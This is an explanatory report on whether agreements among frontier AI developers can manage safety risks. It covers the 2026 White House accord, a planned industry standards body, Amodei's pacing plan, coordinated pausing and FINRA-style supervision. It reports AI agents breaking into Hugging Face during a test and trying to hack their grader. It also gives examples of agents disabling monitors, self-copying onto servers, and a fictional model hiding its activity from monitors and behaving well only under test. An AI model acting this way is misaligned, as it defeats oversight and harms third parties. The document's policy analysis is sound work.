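# Which AI safety risks industry-led mutual regulation can address, and which it cannot

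## What industry-led mutual regulation is, and which risks are at issue

In industry-led mutual regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), competing companies agree on safety rules and apply them to one another without being legally required to. These companies are frontier developers, or "labs", which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their agreements can cover how members test a new model, what they tell one another when something goes wrong, who may inspect their work, and how fast they build the next model.

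In September 2026, six American companies signed a one-page safety accord at the White House, and three of them were already planning a standards body of their own. How much confidence such industry-led efforts deserve depends a good deal on the risk. A rule that helps keep an AI system under its developer's control may do nothing for a worker whose job the system takes over, even if every company follows the rule fully.

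### How it differs from company policy, supervised self-regulation and law

A company's own safety policy binds no other company. Anthropic, for example, wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, and can revise it. Under mutual regulation, a lab can expect certain conduct from its rivals and can object, in public or inside a joint body, when they fall short.

A self-regulatory organisation is an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members. In some older industries, a government agency supervises this body. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokers. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, and it can fine members or bar them from the business. A body that companies set up by themselves does not automatically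 get any of these powers.

Law applies even to companies that decline to join an industry scheme. In 2025, California enacted a statute requiring large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, with civil penalties for violations.

An arrangement can also be voluntary without being mutual. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to draw up a framework under which the government can review frontier models. In August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and accepted it. Because the government does the reviewing, the framework gives rival companies no power over one another. They may not even be able to compare how they are treated, because the administration decided not to publish the framework, as Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported.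 Smaller labs were unhappy with that decision.

### What developers can agree on

The burden that possible agreements place on developers ranges from almost none to very heavy. The least burdensome are agreements to share information, such as a newly discovered way of getting round a model's safeguards or a training method that made a model more honest. A company can do this without giving up its trade secrets or changing its release schedule. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023, began largely with this kind of cooperation. In Google's *Frontier Model Forum* announcement, its founders promised to advance technical evaluations and build a public library of solutions to support best practice.

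Common tests require more of companies, since each gives up the freedom to choose tests on which its own model looks good. They also require agreed evaluation methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, pointed out that no such methods exist for loss of control or for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors with little or no human work. It found none even for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where testing has a longer history. The framework proposed that CAISI, the federal government's centre for AI standards, develop methods later with the companies being evaluated. Until such methods exist, members of an industry body could run identical tests and still not know what a good score meant.

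Incident reporting requires a company to disclose its own failures to the other members or to a shared office. This is difficult partly because disclosure is embarrassing and partly because it is hard to define which incidents count. A lab whose agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) exceeds its permissions a hundred times a day needs to know which of those cases it must report. The institute compared this problem to the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it in 2022. Private companies can perhaps agree on a definition faster than federal regulators, but each would have a reason to prefer the one that covers the fewest of its own incidents.

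With outside audits, members no longer have to rely on one another's word. An auditor may examine a finished model, or may read internal records and question staff. Some developers have begun to admit embedded evaluators, who have continuing access similar to an employee's. An audit's value depends on how much the auditor can see and whether the company can stop the auditor from publishing. It also depends on the steps before it, because without a common standard an auditor can describe a company's practices but cannot easily judge them inadequate.

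Agreements on the pace of development demand more of companies than other measures do, because they affect what the companies sell. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Developers could in principle do this by capping the computing power used for each new model, waiting a minimum time between generations, or restricting how far they let AI systems run AI research. A company that keeps such a rule while its rivals break it loses customers to them, and it may have trouble finding out that they broke it. Pacing therefore depends on all the less demanding measures, including tests to show when a model has reached a threshold and auditors to confirm that no company has secretly passed it.

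A joint pause is the most demanding kind of agreement. Every member stops training more capable models until some condition holds, for example until researchers can show that they know how to keep such models under control. Advocates of a pause often want governments, not companies, to agree to it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such an agreement, aimed at systems that would surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. It cites documented misbehaviour by existing models, in the laboratory and in ordinary use, as proof that current training methods do not reliably produce agents that people could trust with the means to disempower them. A pause among companies would need no treaty, but it would bind only the companies that joined, and only for as long as they chose to stay.

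### The arrangements that exist or are planned

The current round of agreements grew out of both public alarm and industry planning. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI said on 15 September, amid rising fear about AI, that the largest AI companies were working on a standards body. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already in talks before he made that appeal, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

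Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are the founders of a new body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Jiemian News, *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic的人工智能安全组织正逐步成型*, 2026). People familiar with the plan told The Information that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). The labs had first wanted federal oversight, then turned to a body of their own modelled on FINRA (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

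Its purpose is to set safety standards for frontier models, and the choice of FINRA as a template suggests that the founders also want a way to enforce them. But the comparison is weakest on enforcement. FINRA can discipline brokers because they must be members to trade and because a federal agency backs its rules. A body without government oversight needs another source of authority, perhaps contracts between its members, or customers and insurers who insist on its approval. Otherwise, a developer that disliked a ruling could leave and keep training models.

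When the plan became public in late September, it was also unclear whether the wider industry would accept the body and how the body would divide work with government regulators, according to the Chinese financial news service Cailian's *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026). The three founding companies can write a standard for themselves, but wider acceptance matters a great deal because Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also train frontier models and are not founders.

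President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Nvidia mainly sells the chips that AI developers use. Microsoft, a founder of the Frontier Model Forum, is not on the list.

The document has two names, which news readers could easily mistake for two agreements. Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", but the description in the text is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which some commentators prefer (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*; Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). "Super intelligence" usually means a machine far more capable than any human, but here it is Trump's preferred term for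 AI in general. On the day of the signing, he also issued a separate executive order making it the federal government's preferred term (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

The accord's central recommendation is that each company adopt four layers of controls and audits. Together, these cover internal controls that monitor what a model can do, audits by independent evaluators, and board oversight, according to Duball and to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories set no penalty for non-compliance. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and spoke of its "self-policing aspect".

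Connor Martin used to negotiate binding agreements with companies for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the federal body that screens foreign investments for national security risks. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, and open to monitoring and enforcement. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (2026), Martin judged that the accord did not meet the same standard. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. Martin also judged the accord less detailed than the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies in 2023.

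Commentators who view the accord more favourably do not dispute its legal status, but they disagree with Martin about whether a voluntary start is worth having. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard, but noted that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* reported that the accord left room for later federal legislation.

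The accord's four layers are measures for each company to take on its own. A company that adopted all of them would have a better safety policy but no obligations to its rivals. The mutual part of the accord is a single promise near the end that the companies "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", which is also the only promise that uses the word "will". If the accord becomes mutual regulation in the full sense, it will be through what those meetings produce.

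### The risks

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, in ways those people cannot readily correct or stop. Such events vary widely in size, so Charlotte Stix and colleagues, in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), distinguish three degrees of loss of control by how severe the harm is and how long it lasts.

Deviation is the mildest of the three. An example is a coding agent that switches off a monitoring tool because the tool slows down its task, provided its operators notice, restore the tool and repair the damage. In bounded loss of control, the harm is serious and hard to stop, but people can still contain it. For example, a system might copy itself onto servers in several countries, so that companies and governments need weeks of joint work to remove it. Strict loss of control is permanent. People have no realistic way to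 regain control, and the outcome could include human extinction.

The degree of loss of control affects what developers can base an agreement on. Deviations happen often enough for companies to count, compare and learn from them, much as airlines do with near misses. Nobody can learn from experience of strict loss of control, so a rule against it has to rest on forecasts and indirect signs, such as a model's behaviour in staged tests. Companies that agree on how to report deviations would still need to agree on what counts as a warning of something worse.

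Misuse occurs when people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, such as by carrying out cyberattacks or making biological weapons. It can look the same as a loss of control. An agent might break into a hospital's network because a criminal told it to, which is misuse, or because breaking in was a convenient way to reach a harmless goal, which is a loss of control. The two need different remedies. Developers address misuse by screening users, refusing dangerous requests and guarding the model against theft, but the model itself can remain unreliable even if all these measures work perfectly.

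Concentration of power is the danger that a company, a government or a small group uses AI to gain a position that courts, voters, competitors and other states can no longer check. AI may make this easier by doing work that once needed the cooperation of many people, who could refuse. Economic disruption includes job losses, falling wages in some occupations, and changes too quick for workers and public budgets to adjust to. Neither risk requires a malfunction. A model that does exactly what its developer and customers want may bring them about faster, so safety tests for misbehaviour will tend to miss them.

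The last group is everyday harms to users, such as wrong medical advice from a chatbot, a teenager's dependence on an artificial companion, a leak of private conversations, or a biased assessment of a job application. Each case is small compared with a catastrophe, but there are many of them and they are happening now. Companies may also profit from some of these harms, since a product may earn more if it holds a lonely user's attention for longer.

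### Six questions to ask of any agreement

Whether an agreement among developers suits a given risk depends on six factors, and an agreement can do well on some and badly on others.

1. Do members gain by keeping it? Signing costs little, and the test comes when a company could profit by breaking the rule. A developer has its own reasons to want systems that obey it. It has much weaker reasons to reduce an externality, which is a cost of its activity that falls on others and that it does not pay.

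2. Can anyone check compliance? Even companies that sincerely want to keep an agreement may abandon it if they suspect that the others are cheating. It is fairly easy to see whether a company has published a test report. It is far harder to see what the company is training in its own data centres, or how much of the research there it has handed over to AI.

3. Is it lawful? Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back output, and a promise to develop AI more slowly can look like exactly that. Amodei has asked the United States government to waive antitrust restrictions so that labs can cooperate on safety. Sharing a test method raises fewer difficulties than agreeing on a release date.

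4. Do bodies of this kind discipline their members? A standards body lives on its members' fees and goodwill, and its largest members are usually the ones it would find hardest to punish. Other industries have tried the same thing, some of them for decades, so there is a record to consult.

5. Are those who create the risk inside the agreement? A rule among a few American companies does not bind a Chinese developer, a start-up that stays out, or a person who downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can obtain, run and modify. For some risks it may be enough to bind the leaders. For others a single outsider can undo the work of all the members.

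6. Do those who would be harmed have a say? Developers will naturally write rules about the dangers that they themselves recognise and fear. Workers, users, and people in countries with no frontier developer may rank the dangers differently, and they have no seat when companies negotiate with one another. Their absence also makes regulatory capture more likely, in which the companies that the rules are meant to restrain come to control the rules or the rule-maker. With a body that those same companies founded, staffed and paid for, it may be hard to say at what point capture would begin.

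## The case that developers can begin with loss of control themselves

Many people at frontier labs think loss of control is the risk their companies are best placed to tackle together. Few companies can create it, and all of them would suffer from it. They know more than anyone else about how to prevent it, and they can act before a legislature does.

### Why this risk may suit an agreement

Small groups agree more easily than large ones. Only companies with enormous computing power can train frontier models, where the most dangerous new abilities are likely to appear first, whereas anyone with an internet connection can try to misuse a chatbot. Five of the six companies that signed the White House accord train frontier models. The number of frontier developers may grow, though. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, already writes of "a sizable number of actors" that can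 build powerful AI.

A system that escaped its developer's control would threaten the developer too. It might damage the company's research or computers, and a bad enough accident at one lab would probably lead to lost customers and emergency laws for the others. The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss ‘confident’ industry can police AI safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other technology executives say there are incentives to limit advances in AI. Job losses, by contrast, mostly affect people outside the companies developing AI.

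The argument from knowledge is that control depends mostly on what happens inside a lab. In Amodei's account, what matters is how carefully a developer trains a model, how well researchers can look inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. Most of this happens before any outsider sees the model. An official writing a rule about training would first have to ask the labs how they train models.

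The last part of the case is that developers can act faster than governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Amodei wrote that in four years AI models had gone from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI developers. A law can take four years to pass and come into force, while a company can change its rules for the next training run in a few days.

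### The Hugging Face incident

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control. If AI systems built their own successors, people would depend much more on the methods they use to secure, monitor and shape those systems. Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development, in which the leading labs would have to take part and show that they had slowed down. It gave few details, and some readers doubted its motives. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said the proposal did not seem to be a genuine call to slow down. The software developer Manton Reece (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, pointed out that a pause would be convenient for a company with billions of dollars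 coming in.

The danger became much more concrete when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, during an internal OpenAI test. The agents were supposed to be solving a set of cybersecurity problems. According to OpenAI's account in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they concluded that Hugging Face might have the solutions and broke in to look for them. One of the models was an unreleased system that refused fewer requests than usual, so the incident may be a poor guide to how a public product behaves. But developers also have to control their models before release.

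Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents behaved like a fanatically devoted collective. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worried about what a more capable swarm would do if its aims were just as far from what its developers intended. He forecast that within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast assumes that the models' alignment does not improve in the meantime.

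Amodei's essay argues that every frontier company should act as though the attack had happened to it, rather than treat it as a rival's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. OpenAI could fix its own carelessness alone, but if the cause lies in training methods that all the labs share, each of them has a reason to want the others to fix it too, which strengthens the case for mutual regulation.

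The incident and the speed at which AI had begun to help build its own successors changed Amodei's mind. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) also points to an Anthropic researcher who resigned in early September with a dire public warning. Within days, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all said AI development needed to slow down.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay proposed a plan for pacing in three steps:

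1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who check whether it follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the models themselves. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that those governments comply.

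The companies do not have to take the steps strictly in order, and Amodei expects some to be much harder than others. Embedded evaluators come first because without them no company could check whether another was keeping its promise to slow down.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when others first called for one, because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, so extra time is now more useful. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously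 wrong. The delay would also give the public longer to debate how to use the technology.

The plan relies on governments more than one might expect from a company's proposal. A developer can take only the first step entirely on its own, and even there Amodei calls on governments to make other frontier companies match Anthropic. In the second step, some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult, so Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver. Diplomats would have to handle the third step.

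According to Huamani and Chan, Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Amodei compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent. In this view, a country that slowed from extremely fast to only somewhat fast would lose little strategic advantage, and AI would be much safer. The most difficult agreement would substantially limit the overall rate of AI development, or even pause it.

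Amodei also has a theory of how one company's voluntary step can spread to others, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in the November essay. Many people take jobs at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few recruits do so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. This evidence comes from Amodei himself, who heads the company that benefits. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other company about the practice's importance.

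### Acting without waiting for the law

Altman replied to Amodei's essay on 12 September, the day it appeared. He agreed that pacing was needed and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators with employee-like access (reply reproduced in Reece, *Pacing the frontier*, 2026). Over the next two days he went further than Amodei on one point, saying that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting work (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, 2026).

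Altman wrote that companies' older safety policies dealt mainly with releasing models and neglected what happens during development. OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that an activity is acceptably safe, before any training run that it expects to increase capability significantly. Altman also wants the industry to share standards for misalignment, monitoring and safety (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman: OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow AI down*). OpenAI has also delayed some frontier training and moved part of its computing power to monitoring and safeguards, according to *OpenAI奥尔特曼称AI行业自律可守住安全底线* (2026), from the Chinese technology site ITHome.

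All of this except the shared standards is company policy, which OpenAI could reverse without breaking a promise to anyone. Altman might see no problem with that, since he has argued that a company should not make its safety work conditional on what its rivals do (reported in Constantin (2026), *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says*). A company that held to this principle would be a reliable member of any agreement. But Altman also concedes that safety cases and monitoring have significant costs, and a company that bears them alone may fall behind.

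At a conference in San Francisco on 15 September, Altman said he was very confident that the industry could proceed safely, and that companies should be ready to slow down or even stop if they could not. He accepted that some accidents were unavoidable and wanted AI companies to report them openly, as airlines do. As Zhao reports it in *Altman：AI行业能够应对安全风险，媒体报道方式令人失望*, Altman attributed the safety of flying to accident reporting, accumulated experience and oversight by federal agencies. So the comparison supports public regulation at least as much as it supports an agreement among companies.

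Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was less confident. He thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. In a statement quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common "until shared safety bars are established" and wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. Voluntary restraint here is a temporary measure until a standard is agreed, and it depends on companies slowing down before they know that others will do the same. Pachocki's view also limits the argument from knowledge, because developers can know more about control than anyone else and still not know enough to keep scaling responsibly.

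John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, would prefer that the labs voluntarily design coordination mechanisms before the US government steps in, The Decoder reported. He said this when he signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies asked the government to support international tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Engineers who understand training may be more likely to write rules that work in practice. But the labs would also decide what the mechanisms leave out, and a government that steps in later may find those choices hard to change.

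### How a coordinated pause would work

Alaga and Schuett, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had published a fairly detailed design for mutual restraint three years earlier. *Coordinated pausing* (2023) proposed that when one developer finds a sufficiently dangerous model, every participating developer should pause work on similar models. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though respondents did not have to say how dangerous those capabilities would need to be.

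Suppose three fictional developers, Halden, Mirel and Tarn, have adopted the scheme. Halden uses a model that is still in training to help review its monitoring software. Its staff discover that the model has been approving changes that hide the model's own activity from the monitors.

Under the scheme, a developer pauses whenever a model fails a set of evaluations. Alaga and Schuett designed it around dangerous capabilities, such as skill at finding flaws in software. Halden's problem is what its model tends to do, so the agreement would also have to include alignment evaluations. Alaga and Schuett thought this was possible but did not work out the details or specify how bad a result must be to count as a failure. That threshold must be low enough to catch dangerous models without making developers pause constantly.

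Once the model fails, Halden stops training it and similar models. It also holds back their release, restricts access to similar models that customers already use, and stops publishing related research. None of this would work for an open-weight model, because Halden could not take back downloaded copies. Alaga and Schuett therefore wanted participants not to release the weights of frontier models.

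Halden can warn Mirel and Tarn by writing to them directly, by announcing the problem publicly, or through a third party. The researchers thought a third party might avoid some of the antitrust concerns. A useful warning has to describe the sabotage well enough for Mirel and Tarn to look for it in their own models, but Halden will not want to share details of its training methods.

**The joint pause.** Mirel and Tarn now stop developing and releasing models that resemble Halden's. Models may be similar in architecture, size, training data or computing power, and Alaga and Schuett did not settle how similar they must be for the pause to apply. Suppose Mirel stops because it trains its models in much the same way as Halden, while Tarn insists its design is different and continues. If the agreement does not define similarity, Mirel has no good way to object.

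**Analysis.** Halden isolates the model, guards it more closely against theft, and investigates why it failed. Perhaps training rewarded the model for finishing work quickly, and the monitors slowed it down. Halden then retrains the model and adds controls, such as blocking its access to the monitoring software. Outside auditors can repeat the tests. Alaga and Schuett warned that existing methods might not be enough to make a model safe, in which case the pause could last a long time.

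**Resumption.** Work starts again only when the model reaches a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett suggested setting higher than the threshold for pausing. The retrained model might have to pass harder and more varied tests. This may not be enough for Halden, because a model that has already deceived its monitors might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. A good result would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a model whose only problem was that it was too good at hacking.

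Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has the power to hold developers to it.

| Version | Who checks compliance | Who decides when work resumes | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer for itself | Developers can ignore public pressure |
| Pausing agreement | The developers, who can impose penalties under a contract | The developers together | A developer can pay the penalty and carry on |
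| Mutual auditor | One auditor hired by all the developers | The auditor | Developers may not want to give one auditor so much power |
| Required pausing | A regulator | The regulator, with advice from the auditor | Governments may be slower to act than companies |

In the voluntary version, Halden could fix its model quietly, and Mirel might never learn that its own models had the same fault. A pausing agreement would require Halden to tell the others. With a mutual auditor, Halden's silence would matter less, because the auditor runs the tests itself and is allowed to warn every participant. If the law required pausing, Halden would have to inform a regulator, which would then alert Mirel and Tarn.

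Alaga and Schuett thought the mutual auditor was the most promising version, close to the best balance between what would help society and what developers might accept. One variation lets each company choose its own auditor, but a developer that had fallen behind might then try to trigger a pause to catch up. They also recommended that the Frontier Model Forum, then two months old, require companies to commit to pausing as a condition of membership. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could adopt the same rule if companies valued membership enough to accept it.

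### A first step or an alternative to law

Supporters of immediate voluntary action disagree about what should follow it. Alaga and Schuett saw purely voluntary pausing as an interim solution until developers or governments adopted firmer measures. They were uneasy even about a binding contract among companies, because they thought democratic institutions had to be involved if AI seriously threatened public safety.

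Amodei also wants legislation, and was already arguing in June 2026 that government should be able to block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The November essay proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and provide for pacing. Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards following that framework. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the essay also says that states should be free in most areas to set stricter rules than a federal law, and that a company that complies should still be liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care.

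Londono, of the Cato Institute, welcomed the White House accord for leading towards self-regulation, which seems to be the goal here rather than a step towards a statute. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that AI needs no new regulations, according to *Sam Altman says world should trust AI firms to keep technology safe* (Cherry Martin, 2026).

People who prefer self-regulation to statute usually argue that an industry body can revise a bad rule quickly, while a legislature may leave it in force for years. Large companies can also afford to comply with complicated laws that would ruin a small competitor. These worries are reasonable because there is no agreed test for loss of control. But an industry body can also quickly weaken a strict rule, perhaps just when it has begun to cost members money.

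The two groups could support the same agreement for some time, since both want developers to start before Congress acts. They would probably disagree over a company like Tarn, which keeps training while the others pause. Amodei's framework would give the government power over such a company, whereas a purely voluntary body could do little more than criticise or expel it.

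## The case that government must stand behind the rules

If an industry body expelled Tarn, the fictional developer that kept training while its rivals paused, Tarn could keep operating, though it would miss some meetings and perhaps lose some customers. An American stockbroker expelled from FINRA, the industry's own regulator, would have to close, because brokers cannot trade without belonging to it.

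Many people who accept that developers know most about controlling AI still think the rules need this kind of state backing. Some would let the companies draft the rules while an agency supervises them. Others want the government to decide for itself which models are too dangerous to release.

### How FINRA works

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has governed American financial markets through self-regulatory organisations since 1934. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) explains how the system works and how Congress could copy it for AI.

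A company that wants to sell shares to the public can choose between stock exchanges with different rules, but a brokerage firm has only FINRA. More than 3,000 firms compete under FINRA's rules, and none can escape a strict rule by leaving. Developers can stay out of a voluntary AI body, and those most likely to break its rules are the least likely to join.

FINRA writes its own rules, but the SEC has final authority over them. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them while the public comments. Major changes need public comment and SEC approval first, which often takes a few months. Both processes are much faster than passing a law. They also make it hard for the industry to weaken a rule quietly, since FINRA would have to publish the weaker version and the SEC could restore the old one.

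FINRA also inspects its members and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. A voluntary body could write fines into a contract, but it could not stop a company from doing business. Appeals to an outside authority would be valuable in AI too, because a lab might suspect its rivals of using the body to hold it back.

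Industry fees pay for FINRA, whose $1.3 billion budget is almost as large as the SEC's. The SEC currently requires most of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry, whereas the founders of a voluntary body can choose whatever board they like.

Supervision has not always kept the industry's regulator honest. In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide and cost investors money. FINRA's predecessor was supposed to police these dealers, who were also its members. After the scandal broke in 1994, the SEC required more varied boards, with some seats reserved for the public. Thomas counts such reforms in the model's favour, since a new body can learn from old mistakes. But the SEC acted after investors had lost money, and after a strict loss of control there might be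 no chance to reform the regulator.

### Supervised self-regulation for AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief executive at the time, proposed an AI version of FINRA. The United States would lead a standards body that vets frontier models before release and can slow the whole industry if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The industry would fund the body and technical experts would staff it, but it would work under US government oversight (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog*, 2026, drawing on an interview with Axios). Hassabis regarded the cyber risks of current models as an early warning of more dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities.

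Altman and Amodei published their own plans at about the same time. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that all three men wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the federal government's role. That disagreement matters because an industry body without a government agency above it, such as the planned Standards Authority, lacks most of FINRA's powers.

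In Thomas's more detailed version of the law, Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every company above certain thresholds to join a self-regulatory organisation. The thresholds might be based on computing power, revenue and research spending, so that they cover frontier labs but exempt most newcomers. The agency would recognise the Frontier Model Forum as the industry's organisation. Every major frontier lab except xAI already belonged to the forum when Thomas was writing in April 2026.

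Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors the agency approves. Labs could lend safety researchers to the committees that write the audit rules. The agency would have the final say over rules and penalties, partly because the US Constitution limits how much public power Congress can give a private body.

Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above a threshold on a test of biological risk. Its developer must run further safety tests and submit the results before release. If the results are inadequate, the developer must make the model safer or withhold it. If the developer releases the model anyway, the Forum can suspend it and impose fines with the force of federal law. If the Forum does nothing, perhaps because the offender is one of its most powerful members, the agency can go to court itself.

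That last power may be the most important. FINRA can bar one of its 3,000 firms without much effect on the market, but an AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, each with great political influence. Thomas accepts that this concentrates power and wants strong protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. He also thinks officials could watch a dozen labs more closely than the SEC can watch thousands of brokers. This seems right for published test results, but much of what officials would need to see happens inside the lab.

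Thomas would limit the organisation to catastrophic risks that the labs have identified, including autonomous behaviour by AI systems. The proposal deliberately leaves out job losses and copyright.

### An agency that can block a model

Amodei's June 2026 essay argued that government should have power over frontier models similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's power to ground unsafe aircraft. Anthropic had previously supported laws that mainly required companies to disclose their safety procedures, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take. A detailed law written then might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Amodei thought this period of uncertainty was over because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed the company enough that it restricted access.

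Under the June proposal, models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to be tested in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three risks. Government could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, and the law would include protections against political favouritism.

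Amodei left open whether a government agency or government-licensed private organisations should do the testing. Licensing private testers would let government draw on expertise it does not have. Thomas doubts that it would save much work, because an agency can only tell whether a private tester's results are valid by developing and running its own tests.

Private testers also have a reason to be lenient if the companies they assess can choose them. Under Anthropic's accompanying framework, evaluators would therefore be rated and assigned to companies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Developers would publish risk reports at least twice a year, report serious security incidents to the agency within 15 days, and face civil penalties for false statements.

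By October, Anthropic was showing lawmakers a draft bill with a high threshold for blocking a model. According to Politico's description, quoted in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026), government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Hugging Face attack did so little damage that officials might have struggled to justify blocking the models behind it, even if they had foreseen the attack. A high threshold protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but it could also make officials wait until a model is very dangerous.

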